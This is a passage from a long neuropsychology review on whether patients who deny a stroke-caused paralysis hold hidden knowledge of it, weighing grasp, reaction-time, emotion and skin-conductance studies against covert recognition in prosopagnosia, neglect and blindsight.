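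Both the deniers and the aware patients gave lower ratings to the dangerous actions. The deniers may have been drawing on some knowledge of the paralysis, or they may just have been wary of danger, as nearly everyone is. A patient who would rather not handle a pan of hot water has a reason to say "I can't". D'Imperio and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out wariness. It is the simpler explanation, and it looks more likely because the aware patients lowered their ratings too.

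The deniers also gave lower ratings to actions involving the whole body, such as walking or standing up, than to those involving only the upper body, but the aware patients did not. D'Imperio and colleagues suggest this might be a trace of implicit awareness. Standing up is dangerous only for someone who is paralysed, whereas lighting a candle or hammering a nail carries some risk for anyone. They also offer more ordinary explanations. The patients all used wheelchairs, which made the problem with their legs obvious, and they practised whole-body movements daily in rehabilitation but rarely tried the two-handed actions.

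The deniers gave lower ratings while attempting the actions than they had in the interview (p < 0.01). But a denier who lowers a rating from 8 to 4 has told the examiner that something is wrong, so this knowledge is not covert. To show that deniers avoid danger without admitting the reason, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they let patients decline an action and counted how often they did.

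### Why a choice and a grasp can give different answers

Ramachandran's patients almost always chose the two-handed task, while Moro and colleagues found that some patients who denied their paralysis moved their grip towards the middle of the object. Both results can be correct, and the same patient could show both behaviours.

Choosing between tasks is much like answering a question aloud, because the patient has to imagine doing each task, and someone who believes that their left arm works will imagine it helping. Moro and colleagues' patients had all said they would use two hands, and they would probably also have chosen the two-handed task if offered $5 for it.

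A grasp can also draw on information that is not available when the patient chooses, such as the sight and weight of the object. And a choice is as coarse as a yes-or-no answer, so with prizes of $5 and $2, a doubt strong enough to move the hand a few centimetres might still be too weak to change the choice.

Differences between the patients may also matter, because the studies mostly tested different people. Some of the 73 patients who took the Errand Choice Test had also been watched by Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) as they carried out two-handed tasks. Comparing each person's choices with what their hands did would show directly whether a patient can show knowledge of the paralysis in one but not the other, but the Errand Choice Test paper does not make that comparison.

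## Do emotions and bodily reactions reveal knowledge of the paralysis?

A patient can think over which task to choose, but emotional reactions are harder to control. If a patient who denies a paralysis has registered it at some level, words about paralysis might distract or upset them, which could slow their responses or make them sweat.

### Words that slow the deniers

In *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007) looked for this kind of delay with an attentional-capture task. In such tasks, people respond to a target while an irrelevant word appears, and their speed can change if the word catches their attention. The critical words concerned disability from hemiplegia. Patients who knew about their paralysis responded faster when one of these threatening words appeared, while the deniers responded more slowly. Nardone and colleagues attribute the effect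 to newly learned associations with the disability words. They also compare the deniers' slowing to a pattern that earlier researchers called repression.

The words clearly had some effect, but the deniers slowed down, which is the opposite of what the patients who knew they were paralysed did. CB's grip on the tray, by contrast, resembled that of patients who knew. Without a further assumption, the aware patients are the best guide to how knowledge of a paralysis affects the task, so the deniers' slowing does not suggest hidden knowledge. It would if we assumed, for instance, that keeping an unwelcome thought out of mind takes effort when a word prompts it.

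Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 14 patients who had right-hemisphere strokes and paralysis on the left. Seven of them denied the paralysis. The patients heard or read short sentences with the last word missing and had to finish each one with an unrelated word. Given "She posted the…" (an invented example), a patient would have to hold back "letter" and say something like "cloud". Some sentences were about paralysis and its consequences, some about unrelated unpleasant things, and some were neutral. *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), King's College London's account of the study, explains that if patients were unconsciously aware of the paralysis, the emotional content of the sentences about it would slow them down.

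The other unpleasant sentences rule out a general reaction to bad news, and the neutral sentences provide a baseline for patients who are slow at everything. Suppose a denier takes 4.0 seconds on neutral sentences, 4.5 on unpleasant ones and 5.5 on those about paralysis. Unpleasantness adds half a second, and paralysis adds another second. An aware patient might take 4.0, 4.5 and 4.6 seconds, so paralysis adds only a tenth of a second. These numbers are invented, but the real result had the same pattern. Compared with the aware patients, the deniers were significantly slower on the paralysis sentences than on the other unpleasant ones, relative to the neutral baseline.

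On a different occasion the patients rated how far each sentence applied to them. The deniers said that the sentences about paralysis did not.

### How strong is the result?

Six of the seven deniers also differed individually from the aware group, but the group comparison of response times is better evidence of hidden knowledge. The individual analysis measured the gap between a patient's slowing and the same patient's ratings. Low ratings widen that gap by themselves, and the deniers were in the study because they deny this sort of thing. A patient could therefore be among the six with only modest slowing, a problem the group comparison does not have.

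The 95% confidence interval for six out of seven is about 42% to nearly 100%, which overlaps with the interval for adapted grasps among the deniers in Moro and colleagues' study. Slowed responses may be more common than adapted grasps, but the two studies are too small to show it.

Collecting the ratings in a separate session kept them from drawing attention to the purpose of the sentences, but it also created a problem, because a denier's awareness can change within minutes. A patient who was briefly aware of the paralysis during the sentence task and in denial during the ratings would appear to have hidden knowledge. This is unlikely to have happened with most of the seven patients, but asking each of them about the arm right after the sentence task would have been an easy check.

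Poor inhibition could also explain the slowing. If the sentences about paralysis had more obvious endings, patients who find it hard to suppress a word would take longer on them, whatever they knew about the arm. In Moro and colleagues' sample, deniers scored lower on average than aware patients (11.7 against 15.9) on a test of frontal-lobe functions, which include inhibition. But when a later study from Fotopoulou's group gave eight deniers and eight aware patients a standard sentence test of the same kind, the two groups did about equally well. Poor inhibition is therefore not an obvious explanation, though excluding it would require comparing the individual sentences.

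### Does hospital talk explain the slowing?

Simple exposure to words about paralysis cannot explain the results. People notice words they have met recently, but both the deniers and the aware patients had been on stroke wards, where patients hear about weak arms and paralysis every day. The same conversation may still affect the two groups differently. When a doctor mentions the paralysed arm, an aware patient hears something familiar, while a denier hears the start of an argument in which doctors, therapists and relatives all say that the arm does not move. After a few weeks of this, words about paralysis could put a denier on guard.

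A patient whose doctors have said that the arm is paralysed could learn that other people believe this without having registered the paralysis itself. Nardone and colleagues' "newly-learned associations" are consistent with either possibility. So is King's College London's conclusion that information about the disability "has been unconsciously laid down in their memories", since that information could be what the doctors said.

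Researchers could separate these accounts by using sentences about activities that nobody has discussed with the patient since the stroke. If a man slows down at a sentence about rowing, which he has not tried and no one has mentioned, his own experience of the arm explains this better than the arguments on the ward do. Researchers could also test patients in the first day or two, before many of these arguments have taken place.

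Both accounts would explain why the words trouble deniers more than aware patients, who already accept the paralysis and so face no conflict. The accounts differ over whether the denial conflicts with something the patient has registered or with what the staff keep saying. These results fit both accounts, but the topic of paralysis does seem to have a special significance for most of these deniers, beyond being unpleasant.

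### Damage to the insula

Fotopoulou and colleagues also compared the patients' brain damage. The main difference between the deniers and the aware patients was that the deniers' lesions reached the front of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Their lesions also involved the basal ganglia, deep white matter, areas that control movement, and limbic structures, which play a part in emotion. The one denier without implicit awareness had more damage to the cortex, mostly in the frontal lobe but also in the parietal and occipital lobes.

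The researchers proposed, based on this, that the brain registers the failed movements and the accompanying distress, but that the patient can acknowledge this information only if the insula represents it again as a fact about the patient's own body. On their account, damage to the insula prevents this second step, so the information can still slow a response, but the patient does not recognise it as being about them.

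The lesion evidence supports only part of this account. It comes from comparing people who deny a paralysis with people who admit it, so it shows which damage goes with denial, but not why some deniers have implicit awareness and others don't. Fotopoulou's study had only one denier without implicit awareness, and that patient's damage was largely cortical. Moro and colleagues, who had seven deniers without an adapted grasp, instead found that a lack of implicit awareness went with damage to white matter in front of the basal ganglia. The results may differ because the grasp and the sentence task depend on different parts of the brain, or because the samples are too small for the lesion maps to be reliable.

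### Normal feelings about other things

Deniers often seem unconcerned about their paralysis. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou summarise work by Oliver Turnbull's group, including *Negative emotions and anosognosia* (Roberts, Turnbull and colleagues, 2005), as showing that deniers have an apparently normal range of positive and negative emotions but tend to direct them at things other than the paralysis. This counts against an old explanation that damage to the right hemisphere dulls negative emotion in general, so that the patient feels no alarm about the arm and has no reason to look into it.

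Emotion directed at the wrong thing could be a sign of hidden knowledge. Clinicians have described patients who deny their paralysis and show no concern about the arm, but become furious over a small disappointment. The anger may really be about the arm, but people in hospital have plenty of other reasons to be angry or sad, such as being away from home, sleeping badly, and having other people decide when they eat and wash. To link the feeling to the paralysis, researchers would have to show that it rises and falls with something about the paralysis and not with the rest of hospital life.

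Moro and colleagues asked their patients about this link more directly, using a test called Affective Story Recall. The examiner names an emotion, such as anger or rage, and asks for a personal memory of an event that caused it. Ten of the twelve aware patients connected at least one emotion, typically fear or sadness, with their disabilities. Of the twelve deniers, only MD did so. The others made no connection with illness even when the examiner asked specific questions about it.

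MD scored 4 for emotional recall, the maximum, while no aware patient scored above 2. He denied the paralysis in most of his answers about the arm, yet his feelings kept coming back to his illness. A person can be upset about having had a stroke without knowing that it paralysed an arm, so this doesn't establish that he knew about the paralysis. He also did not pass the cut-off in the grasping task, and CB, CF and DG, the three best candidates for implicit awareness in that task, all scored 0 for emotional recall. If both tests measure hidden knowledge of the paralysis, some of the same patients should show signs of it on both, but none did in this small group.

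The eleven zeros are weak evidence about implicit awareness, since the test depends on what patients tell the examiner. Moro and colleagues note that patients must be able to declare an awareness of the illness. A patient who will not say that the arm is paralysed is unlikely to name the paralysis as a source of sadness.

### Criticism makes some deniers more aware

Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The Affective Modulation of Motor Awareness in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, tested whether changing patients' emotions affected their motor awareness. Eight patients who denied their paralysis and eight who were aware of it took a two-part sentence completion test. In the easy part, they completed sentences normally and the experimenter praised them ("Excellent work"). In the hard part, they had to give an unrelated word and the experimenter criticised them ("You are not doing very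 well on this task"). The test did not involve movement, so neither the task nor the feedback gave patients any information about their arms.

Before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about weakness and movement, some of which asked them to try an action such as waving with the left hand. Total scores ranged from 0 (aware) to 7 (unaware). After criticism, the deniers' scores improved by an average of 2.55 points, while those of the aware patients, who had little room to improve, improved by less than one point. After praise, awareness fell slightly across both groups, by 0.57 points.

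One denier at first insisted that she had raised her left arm and clapped. After the criticism, she said that the arm was "not as strong as before the stroke". When asked whether she could tie a knot, she answered, "I'm not so sure now". After trying, she said, "no, I can't do that."

The experimenter's criticism always came in the second part, when patients had had more practice with the questions. Besharati and colleagues therefore tested two more deniers with the hard part and its criticism first. Both improved after criticism, by 5 and 3.5 points, so practice does not explain the improvement. The study also had no condition without feedback, but this is a smaller weakness because praise already provides one comparison.

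This gain in explicit awareness may come from hidden knowledge, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Patients who have just heard that they are doing badly may become less confident about everything they can do, including moving the left arm. Or they may take more notice of a failed attempt that they would otherwise have ignored. The woman with the knot seems to have done some of each, since she became unsure before trying and certain only afterwards.

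A question about the good hand would have helped here, because a general loss of confidence should make a patient doubt that hand too. The questionnaire asked only about weakness in general and about actions with the left hand, both hands or both legs. The researchers did check whether criticism changed awareness of a different problem, leaving out the left side of a drawing, but they tested only three people this way, and only one of them denied a paralysis. Her awareness of the drawing problem stayed the same. One aware patient noticed it more after both criticism and praise, and the increase was larger after praise.

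Besharati and colleagues suggest that damage to the insula and basal ganglia weakens the signals that normally make a person update old beliefs about the body, and that feeling bad may help undamaged areas do the updating. They do not claim that criticism uncovers a hidden belief. Deniers with damage to the front of the insula and to the putamen (part of the basal ganglia) improved less, which fits their suggestion. When the researchers repeated a standard awareness interview one to three days later, the patients were about as unaware as before the experiment.

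The study also gives the clearest evidence against dulled emotion in the deniers. On a scale from 0 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), patients averaged 3.83 after praise and 2.17 after criticism. The deniers were happier throughout, but their scores dropped about as much as the other group's.

### Are the patients protecting themselves?

Another possibility is that patients deny the paralysis because acknowledging it would be too painful. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, a review of the evidence on emotion, concludes that psychological defence is one of the processes involved. The evidence it cites includes implicit awareness, changes in awareness over time, and the dramatic effects psychotherapy can have on some patients.

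The defence account competes with Fotopoulou's account of the insula, but it presupposes hidden knowledge, because a mind can only protect itself from bad news that has in some way reached it. If the defence account is right, the slowed responses do come from registered information about the arm, and the open question is why the patient can't report it. Supporting the account therefore requires evidence of hidden knowledge other than the denial itself.

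Besharati and colleagues raise two objections to explaining anosognosia by psychological defence alone. First, the disorder follows damage to particular parts of the brain, but a wish to avoid distress should not depend much on where the stroke was. Second, patients became more aware of their paralysis when criticism made them feel worse, whereas distress might be expected to strengthen a defence. A supporter could reply that the distress overcame the defence, but if the defence account is compatible with either outcome, this result does not support it.

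If denial protects patients, those who deny their paralysis should be less distressed than those who know about it, but the findings are mixed. Besharati and colleagues' deniers reported fewer depressive symptoms than the aware patients (p = 0.01). Moro and colleagues found no significant difference in depression or anxiety, and the deniers' average depression score was higher (15.0 against 10.8). Unawareness itself may explain the first result, because people who do not know that they are paralysed have less to be depressed about.

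In King's College London's account of her study, Fotopoulou refers to experiences that people have "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously forgotten". Slower responses can support the claim that the forgetting is unconscious. Showing that it is purposeful would require evidence that the patients gain something by forgetting, which the sentence task does not provide.

### What sweating can and cannot show

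Skin conductance has provided very limited evidence about hidden knowledge of paralysis, and researchers have used it in these patients mostly to study other things. When something alarms a person, the sweat glands become more active and the skin conducts electricity slightly better. The measure seems well suited to this problem because the person does not have to say anything, press a key or hold back a word.

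Hildebrandt and Zieger described the earliest relevant case, a 59-year-old woman with AHP, in 1995. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou report that skin conductance and muscle activity in her paralysed limb changed when she imagined moving or tried to use the hand. These changes suggest that she was trying to move, but, as with bimanual coupling, trying to move is not evidence that she knew the arm was useless. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou call the physiological studies of intention indirect and their results equivocal.

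Later studies measured reactions to pain or the threat of it. Romano, Gandola and colleagues (2014), in *Arousal responses to noxious stimuli in somatoparaphrenia*, studied responses to threatening stimuli approaching the body. Patients with somatoparaphrenia, who believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, reacted less to a threat to that limb. Patients who had impaired awareness of sensation but still felt that the affected limb was their own reacted normally, so the response depended on whether patients felt that the limb was theirs.

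Garbarini, Fossataro and colleagues (2014), in *Embodiment of others' hands elicits arousal responses similar to the own hands*, found the reverse case in patients who mistake an examiner's hand for their own. A painful stimulus to the examiner's hand raised the patients' skin conductance as if it had been applied to them. Here too the response followed the patients' sense of ownership, even though the hand was someone else's and worked normally.

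A needle coming towards an arm alarms healthy people, and it would also alarm a patient who had no knowledge that the arm was paralysed. The reaction requires little conscious thought. *Implicit Selective Attention* (Esposito, Palermo and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence for a fast pathway through deep brain structures to the amygdala, which responds to emotional images even when people are not aware of seeing them. A response to the needle is about as likely without knowledge of the paralysis as with it, so the ratio used earlier to weigh evidence for hidden knowledge is close to 1.

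A missing response is no more informative. Two of the eight deniers in Besharati and colleagues' main experiment had disturbed feelings of ownership, and one of them believed that her left arm belonged to a friend. If such a patient failed to react to a threat, it might be because she did not feel that the arm was hers, whether or not she knew about its paralysis.

A useful test would need a threat whose danger depends on the paralysis. For example, an object could roll towards the left hand slowly enough for anyone with a working arm to pull the hand away. Someone who fully believed that the arm worked should find this less alarming than a fast object that no one could avoid, while someone who had registered the paralysis should find the two about equally alarming. Researchers could also record skin conductance during Fotopoulou and colleagues' sentences and compare the responses to those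 about paralysis with the responses to the other unpleasant ones. Studies of face blindness already compare skin conductance for familiar and unfamiliar faces to look for recognition that the patient cannot report.

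## What do face blindness, neglect and blindsight show about knowledge that cannot be reported?

Researchers have learned more from skin conductance about face blindness than about denied paralysis. People with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, cannot recognise familiar people by their faces, even close relatives and sometimes themselves, but they can still recognise them in other ways, such as by voice. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the evidence, the condition seems to follow damage on both sides of the brain where the temporal and occipital lobes meet.

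### Faces that a patient cannot name

Bauer (1984), in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, used the guilty knowledge test, a method from lie detection. An examiner gives a suspect several possible details of a crime, only one of them true, and looks for a stronger bodily reaction to the true one. Bauer showed a man with prosopagnosia the faces of famous people and of his own family. With each face he gave the man five names, one of them correct, and recorded his skin conductance. The man could not identify any face unaided, and he chose among the five names no better than chance. His skin responses distinguished the correct names from the wrong ones far more accurately than his choices did.

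This design is strong because the wrong names let a researcher know in advance how likely the response is without the knowledge. If nothing in the man's brain had linked the face to a person, the right name should have produced the largest response about one time in five. The corresponding probability was hard to estimate for CB's grip on the tray. If the right name produced the largest response for 12 faces out of 20 (an invented result), chance alone would produce a result at least that good about once in 10,000 attempts.

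*Knowledge without awareness* (Tranel and Damasio, 1985) reports that two patients had frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known but could no longer recognise, but not to strangers' faces. This shows a little less than Bauer's result, because a face might set off a feeling of familiarity before the brain has worked out whose face it is. Bauer's result was a response to the right name among several equally familiar ones, which needs a link to a particular person.

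In 1987, De Haan, Young and Newcombe looked for the same link in reaction times. They asked PH, a man with prosopagnosia, to sort printed names into politicians and other people while ignoring a face shown with each name. He could not recognise the faces, but he was slower when the face came from the other group, such as an actor's face with a politician's name. In Fotopoulou and colleagues' sentence task for deniers, too, a meaning that the patient does not report delays an unrelated response. PH's task is better controlled because researchers can pair the same name with different faces.

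Bobes (2004) lists further effects of this kind. Seeing a face they do not recognise can help patients read out the matching name. Patients also find it easier to match two faces, or to learn which name goes with a face, when the faces are familiar.

People can also consciously recognise a face without a skin response to it. Tranel and Damasio, in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, describe four patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin conductance did not distinguish those faces from others. The skin response is therefore not just a more sensitive measure of ordinary recognition, because these patients would then have shown it too. This also supports the caution about skin conductance in people who deny a paralysis, since a person can know something without showing a skin response.

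One damaged network could explain all of this without a second, intact recognition system that works outside awareness. In this rival account, which Bobes also describes, the network still produces a little activity for a familiar face. That activity is too weak for the patient to name the person, but enough to speed up a response or help with learning.

A recent case fits the weak-activity account well. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024) describe it in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia*. Herschel, a 66-year-old British man, could not recognise King Charles or Paul McCartney from any single photograph, but he recognised each man when the researchers showed him the same photographs of that man together. Several weak cues may have combined to let him name the face. His recognition was brief and inconsistent, much like the awareness some patients have of the paralysis they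 deny.

Covert recognition isn't universal either. The University of Jena's *Prosopagnosia, Phonagnosia, and other Disorders of Person Perception* reports it in many of the patients its researchers studied, and says that prosopagnosia can arise at several stages of face processing. A patient whose damage affects an early stage may have no information about a face's identity, even covertly.

### The burning house

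In 1988 Marshall and Halligan showed a woman with severe left-sided neglect two drawings of a house, one above the other. The drawings were identical except that flames came out of the left side of one house. She said they were the same. When the researchers asked which house she would rather live in, she thought it a silly question, but she reliably chose the one that was not on fire.

When Bisiach and Rusconi repeated the experiment with other patients in 1990, some of them consistently chose the burning house, which nobody who had understood the flames as a fire would choose to live in. A steady preference for either house therefore shows that the left side of the drawing had some effect, but not that the patient had understood the flames as a fire. The same limit applies to the original patient, although the obvious interpretation of her choice is that she had registered the fire without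 being aware of it.

Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, ran a much larger version with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. They added pictures with harmless shading on one side to separate a reaction to fire from a reaction to any extra marks. The patients said whether two pictures were the same and then which one they preferred.

By the researchers' preregistered criteria, one patient, who did not have neglect, reliably preferred the intact pictures while saying that the two pictures were identical. Looser criteria added five more patients, bringing the totals to one of the 21 patients with neglect and five of the 33 without it. All six avoided the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones.

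One case among 54 is weak evidence, because two or three people in a group that size could pass by luck at the usual 5% level. The preference for unshaded pictures is more damaging, because it suggests that the six patients were reacting to clutter or lopsidedness. Marshall and Halligan's patient may have been an exception, but her choices are no longer good evidence that people with neglect grasp the meaning of what they fail to notice.

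### Guessing in the blind field

Blindsight is the ability to respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where the person reports seeing nothing. It can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who named the condition, and his colleagues published their first study of it in 1974. Their patient, DB, reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field, but when they made him guess, he could distinguish lines at different angles, and an X from an O.

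The method depends on guessing. If an examiner asks whether anything is there, the patient says no, and the examiner learns nothing more. In a forced-choice task, the patient must pick one of the answers offered, and the researchers count how often the patient is right.

Most of what researchers know about blindsight comes from one man, GY, who lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident when he was eight. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews the work on him. In a 1997 experiment, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black circle during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, and GY had to say which. At two positions where he knew to expect the circle, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials but reported being aware of it on 65% and 62%.

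Those figures put a lower limit on his accuracy when he reported no awareness. He made two errors at the first position, so even if both were among the 35 trials without awareness, he got 33 of those right, or 94%. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 92% for the second position, and guessing would give about 50% at either.

As with the burning house, the information behind these answers was often cruder than it first appeared. DB could tell X from O but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, and Weiskrantz concluded that he was using the angles of the lines rather than their shapes. GY told red from blue 92% of the time when his eyes were open as the patch appeared, but only 48% of the time, which is chance, when he opened them afterwards. He seems to have relied on the onset of one colour being more noticeable than the onset of the other.

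### Weak sight and a cautious answer

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision, though very poor and strange. On this view, patients have a faint experience but set a high threshold for calling it seeing. The objection predates his paper and applies beyond vision loss. Phillips and Block (2016) point out that when someone discriminates well but reports no awareness, researchers must always consider that the person may have been aware but cautious about saying so.

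Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating what people can perceive from how they choose to answer, shows how this could work. Suppose that every trial produces some level of activity in the visual system. With no light, the level varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With a light, it varies around 1.5 with the same spread. The person says "yes, I saw something" whenever the level passes a threshold. A neutral threshold lies halfway, at 0.75. A cautious person might put it at 2.75:

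| Threshold | Says yes to a light | Says yes to no light |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0.75) | 77% | 23% |
| Cautious (2.75) | 11% | 0.3% |

The cautious person denies seeing nearly nine lights in ten. Now let the same person choose which of two intervals contained the light. No threshold is needed, because the person can just pick the interval with the higher level. The difference between the two levels averages 1.5 and has a standard deviation of √2, so

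P(correct) = Φ(1.5 / √2) ≈ 0.86

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Both people are right 86% of the time. One of them looks like a blindsight patient and the other does not, although they receive exactly the same information. (The 0.86 is also an AUROC, here for telling lights from blanks.)

The cautious threshold in this example is 2 units above neutral because Azzopardi and Cowey measured about that much caution in GY in 1998. His threshold in the two-interval task was close to neutral. Once Azzopardi and Cowey had allowed for this difference, his yes-or-no answers and his forced choices agreed for moving targets.

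If the threshold only reflects how a patient answers, changing the question should move it. Stoerig and Barth asked GY to press a key when he saw a bright spot, and he pressed almost only for spots near the centre and the vertical midline of his vision. When they asked him to press if he was aware of something, he responded to spots across large parts of the supposedly blind area.

A finer scale can have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested GR, a woman who denied any awareness when she could only answer yes or no. They then gave her four options running from no experience to clear experience. Phillips interprets the results as showing that she performed above chance only when she had at least a vague experience.

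GY's descriptions also sound more like poor eyesight than blindness. He compared a moving target to "a mouse under a blanket". Another patient could reach for a light but told Weiskrantz that it "looks like nothing at all".

### What caution does not explain

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau (2021) accept that patients are aware of some targets, particularly fast-moving ones with high contrast. But they argue that a vague sense of something happening cannot explain correct answers about what it was. A person who only knows that a line has appeared still has to guess its angle. They suggest that GY's extra key presses came from this kind of awareness, perhaps because he had learned to notice his own eye movements.

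They also criticise Phillips's use of the patient SL, who, like GR, seemed to perform above chance only when she reported some experience. SL was at chance in four of her five tasks but reported awareness on more than half the trials, so her reports of awareness did not show that she had perceived the feature the researchers asked about.

Their best evidence against simple caution is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the targets in GY's good field until he was equally accurate in both fields. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, so he was not generally cautious about them. But his high bets there tracked his accuracy less closely. He knew he was doing well overall but could not tell which answers were correct.

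In the simple model above, thresholds about 1.7 standard deviations apart would produce 43% and 3% from identical signals. Phillips can explain such a gap if the two fields give GY different kinds of experience. His example is a colour-blind driver who reads a traffic light from the position of the lamp. The driver may answer as accurately as anyone else but would be much more reluctant to claim to have seen red. Similarly, GY could be using a sensation that he doesn't count as seeing. Michel and Lau say that assuming such experiences only to explain the missing reports is ad hoc. They also note that years of practice had not taught GY to judge his individual answers in the blind field.

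The dispute is harder to settle for still targets. GY's yes-or-no answers about them were worse than his forced choices predicted, even after Azzopardi and Cowey allowed for his caution. They later suggested that his threshold for saying yes drifted from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive than he was. Phillips accepts this explanation. Michel and Lau argue that the threshold drifted only for still targets because GY had no experience of them to help him keep it steady.

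This reflects a disagreement about what a threshold is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering. Michel and Lau think there is also a threshold within perception, below which activity in the visual system produces no experience. They point out that cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, and nobody sees a faint elephant as a result. If they are right, showing that a patient has a high threshold does not show that the patient was conscious of what fell below it.

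More careful experiments may not be enough to decide between them. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that researchers studying blindsight first need to agree on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. Assuming awareness whenever there is doubt isn't safe either. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many common procedures are too reluctant to count perception as unconscious and could miss real cases.

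GY was clearly very cautious, but the matched experiment makes it unlikely that general caution alone explains his results. Both sides agree that information a patient does not report can guide the patient's choices, which is the point that matters most for the study of denial. If Phillips is right, though, the patient could report more of this information when asked in a better way, and "covert knowledge" would be too strong a name for it.

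### A flame and a paralysed arm

In all three conditions, the hidden information is about something in front of the patient, such as a face, a flame or a light, whereas in AHP it would have to be about the patient's own impairment.

The patients also differ in what they say about themselves. GY said, "I've lost all the vision to my right", and recalled walking into lamp-posts as a boy. People with prosopagnosia usually know that they can't recognise faces, but many patients with neglect do not notice that they are missing things on one side. What GY's visual system registered about a flashing circle did not contradict his account of his condition, whereas if a man with AHP has registered his paralysis, that information contradicts what he tells the examiner.

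Research on face blindness, neglect and blindsight makes hidden knowledge in AHP more believable, because it shows that brain damage can leave information able to affect a choice, a reaction time or sweating when the patient does not report it. Anyone who thinks the idea of a denier with hidden knowledge is incoherent would have to explain Bauer's patient. But the research does not show that any particular denier has such knowledge, just as Bauer's patient does not show that everyone with prosopagnosia recognises faces covertly.

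GY responded to single events, each lasting less than a second. The nearest equivalent in AHP is a single failed attempt to lift the paralysed arm. Knowing that the arm is paralysed requires a general conclusion from many such failures, and a brain could register each one without drawing that conclusion. Blindsight therefore gives some support to the idea that deniers register failed movements, but much less to the idea that they hold a hidden belief about being paralysed.

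The threshold objection applies almost unchanged to a patient who half suspects the paralysis but still says "I can move it". Cocchini and colleagues' Errand Choice Test resembles a forced-choice procedure, because patients choose between two tasks without having to say that either is difficult. A high threshold for admitting a problem would explain why some patients passed the test after underrating their difficulties on the questionnaire.

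These controls are harder to use in studies of AHP. Bauer could change the name, and Tranel and Damasio could swap a relative's face for a stranger's, but researchers cannot switch a paralysis off for alternate trials, so most AHP studies have had to compare different people.

A researcher could get round the problem by varying the movement. The researcher would ask a patient who denies the paralysis to raise the left arm twice, and a motorised support would lift it on one of the attempts, chosen at random. The patient would then say on which attempt the arm had moved further. A patient who claimed that both attempts had succeeded, but kept picking the assisted one, would have registered the difference between a movement and a failure. This result would not show that the patient knew of the paralysis as a lasting condition. Patients who had lost feeling in the arm would also need to be able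 to see it.

The last difference concerns learning. GY could not tell which of his answers in the blind field were good, but he had found out that he did well there and bet accordingly. He had a correct belief about his abilities without direct access to the information he was using. *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (Schacter, 1990) proposes a block between stored knowledge and awareness, which might explain why a person cannot feel an arm failing to move. But a denier could still learn about the paralysis as GY learned about his guessing, from the results and from what other people say. Deniers get plenty of both, in spilled glasses, failed attempts to clap and daily conversations with doctors, and they go on saying the arm works.

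## Is awareness of a deficit all or nothing?

Someone who denies a paralysis may still accept much of the truth about it. In 1924 Joltrain described a woman whose left side was paralysed by a stroke. She remained unaware of the paralysis until she died 20 days later, but she remembered falling and being unable to get up, and said, "It is curious, it is as if I had been paralysed". McGlynn and Schacter (1989) retell her case in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, which reviews unawareness of seven conditions, including paralysis, memory loss and dementia.

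Several models of awareness are meant to account for patients like her. In some, awareness is a single quantity that a patient has more or less of, while in others it consists of several abilities that a stroke can damage separately.

### Aware of one thing and not another

Some patients know about one paralysed limb but not the other. McGlynn and Schacter describe a 76-year-old woman, first reported by Von Hagen and Ives in 1937, who was well aware of her severe memory problems and her paralysed left arm but denied that her left leg was paralysed. Similarly, NC, one of the twelve deniers in the grasping study by Moro and colleagues, gave unaware answers to three of the nine questions about her arm and all eight questions about her leg. In that study, five patients were less aware of the leg and three were less aware of the arm. Beccherle and colleagues say that awareness of the leg but not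 the arm is more common, so either pattern seems possible.

Awareness can also differ between deficits. In *Anosognosia for plegia*, Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) investigated how specific unawareness is. They tested movement and sensation in 64 people paralysed on one side after a stroke, and asked them to judge their own performance straight after each test. According to Gainotti, 12 of the 42 patients with right-hemisphere damage (29%) were unaware of their weakness, while 8 of the 16 with spatial neglect (50%) were unaware of the neglect.

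Those two percentages come from groups of different sizes and could differ by chance. A study of 57 patients by Jehkonen and colleagues, which Gainotti also cites, is more useful because it compares the two kinds of awareness within each person. Ten patients knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. Neglect may be harder to notice, since a person who does not attend to the left is unlikely to see what they missed there. That would explain the ten patients, but not the two who knew only about their neglect.

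The wording of the question matters too. Marcel and colleagues asked patients to rate how well they could do two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot, from 0 (impossible) to 10 (as well as usual). They also asked how well the examiner could do the tasks if the examiner were in the patient's present state. Both questions require the same knowledge, but the second doesn't require patients to say that they can't do something themselves.

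In a similar comparison, Moro and colleagues asked the deniers about ten activities, including getting dressed, driving and hammering in a nail, and later asked whether a paralysed patient sitting opposite in a wheelchair could do them. CF and MD gave ten wrong answers about themselves and none about the other patient, so they clearly understood what paralysis prevents people from doing. But seven of the eleven patients who took both interviews also misjudged the other patient, even though the wheelchair was a strong hint.

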